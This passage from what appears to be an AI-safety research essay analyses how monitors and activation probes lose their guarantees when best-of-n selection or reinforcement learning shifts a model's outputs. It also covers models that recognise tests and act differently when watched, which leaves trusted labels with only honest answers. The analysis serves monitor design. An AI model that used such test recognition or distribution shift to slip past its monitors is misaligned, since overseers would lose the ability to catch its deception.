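In all of these experiments, the researchers chose how the inputs would change. In deployment, the monitor judges what the model writes, so the model helps determine the monitor's inputs. Taylor and colleagues raised this problem in 2016, writing that the usual guarantees disappear if the other side starts disguising its tanks once a tank classifier is in use.

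One common way of changing a model's outputs has a simple limit. Suppose a developer has the model write $n$ independent answers to each prompt and delivers the one that a scoring program rates highest. Let $P(A)$ be the probability that a single answer belongs to some set $A$. The chosen answer can belong to $A$ only if at least one of the $n$ does, so

$$\Pr[\text{chosen answer in }A]\le 1-(1-P(A))^n\le n\,P(A).$$

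This holds for every set $A$ and every method of choosing, so picking the best of $n$ makes any output at most $n$ times as likely. The density ratio is therefore at most $n$.

Suppose a monitor abstains only in the disagreement region $A$, which contains 0.1% of single answers. If a scoring program selects one answer from $n=100$, the bound $n\,P(A)$ limits the abstention rate to 10%. The exact maximum is 9.5%, which occurs if the program selects a disputed answer whenever there is one. If its scores are unrelated to whether an answer is in $A$, the rate stays at 0.1%. The error rate of a monitor that always answers has the same maximum. With $n=1{,}000$, the bound is 100% and the exact maximum is 63%.

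The calculation assumes that the trusted inputs are single answers from the same model to the same kinds of prompt. It also applies to monitors that read activations, because the model's weights don't change, so the same text produces the same activations. If the developer chooses the best of $n$ at several stages of one answer, the factors multiply, so choosing the best of ten at each of six stages could make an output a million times as likely.

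### Reinforcement learning has no such limit

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself to make high-reward outputs more likely, then draws new outputs from the changed model and repeats. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million, and each round of training doubles its odds. After 20 rounds its probability is about 51%, more than 500,000 times its starting value. The only general limit on this factor is one divided by the starting probability, which can be extremely large for a long text. The number of rounds does not give a tighter limit, because a single round can have a large or a small effect.

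Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from the original, as measured by the *KL divergence*. This is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over the new model's outputs. A limit on the average still allows a very large ratio on some outputs. For example, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 answers gives a KL divergence of at most about 3.6 with natural logarithms, and can raise a 0.1% abstention rate to 9.5%. A trained model with the same KL divergence could raise it to 62% by making every disputed output about 620 times as likely. At a divergence of 6.9, the rate could be 100%.

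These are worst cases, and training for an unrelated reward might not move the outputs towards the disagreement region. But if the reward depends on the monitor's verdicts, training changes the outputs in response to those verdicts, as an adaptive adversary changes its inputs.

Training also affects probes more directly than it affects monitors that read text. After the weights change, the same answer can produce different activations, so a limit on how much the text changes does not limit how much the probe's inputs change. Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which probes had an average AUROC of 0.376 outside the training domain after reinforcement learning, even though the reward did not depend on the probes.

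### Models that can recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when its prompt reveals that it is being tested. Trusted labels for a monitor often come from tests, and the leave-one-out bounds assume that test and deployment inputs are exchangeable. That assumption fails if something in the prompt distinguishes the two. The names Alice and Bob do this in Mallen and colleagues' experiment, and the words "ally" and "rival" do it in Jayabahu's. Those models changed their answers because their developers trained or instructed them to, so the experiments show what would happen to a probe, but not how often models do this on their own.

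How much recognition matters can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose test prompts and deployment prompts ask for the same things. The model recognises a share $r$ of the tests and answers those in a special way. It answers the remaining tests as it would in deployment, where it never believes that it is being tested. Deployment-style answers then make up a share $1-r$ of the test answers, so the density ratio is at most

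$$\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

If the monitor abstains on 0.1% of test answers and the model recognises 90% of tests, the monitor abstains on at most 1% of deployment answers. If the model recognises 99% of tests, the limit is 10%, the same as for the best of 100. If it recognises every test, there is no limit on how often the monitor abstains in deployment. When the recognition rate is already high, a small increase can therefore raise the limit considerably.

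Recognition alone does not harm a text-only monitor if it leaves the model's answers unchanged. It could still affect a probe, because the activations may differ even when the answers are the same.

More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, because if a model recognises every test and is honest whenever it does, the trusted set will contain only honest answers however large it grows. Jayabahu proposes training on both kinds of context, but this requires labelled examples of deception. As Jayabahu acknowledges, a monitor's designers may not have any if nobody has yet caught the model deceiving.

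Designers can restore exchangeability by drawing the trusted inputs at random from real deployment answers. The model writes each answer before the draw, so its behaviour cannot depend on which answers the experts will check. But the experts must label every answer drawn. If they skip proofs that are too long to judge, the labelled answers are no longer a random sample, and the monitor again has no trusted labels for the cases where they matter most.
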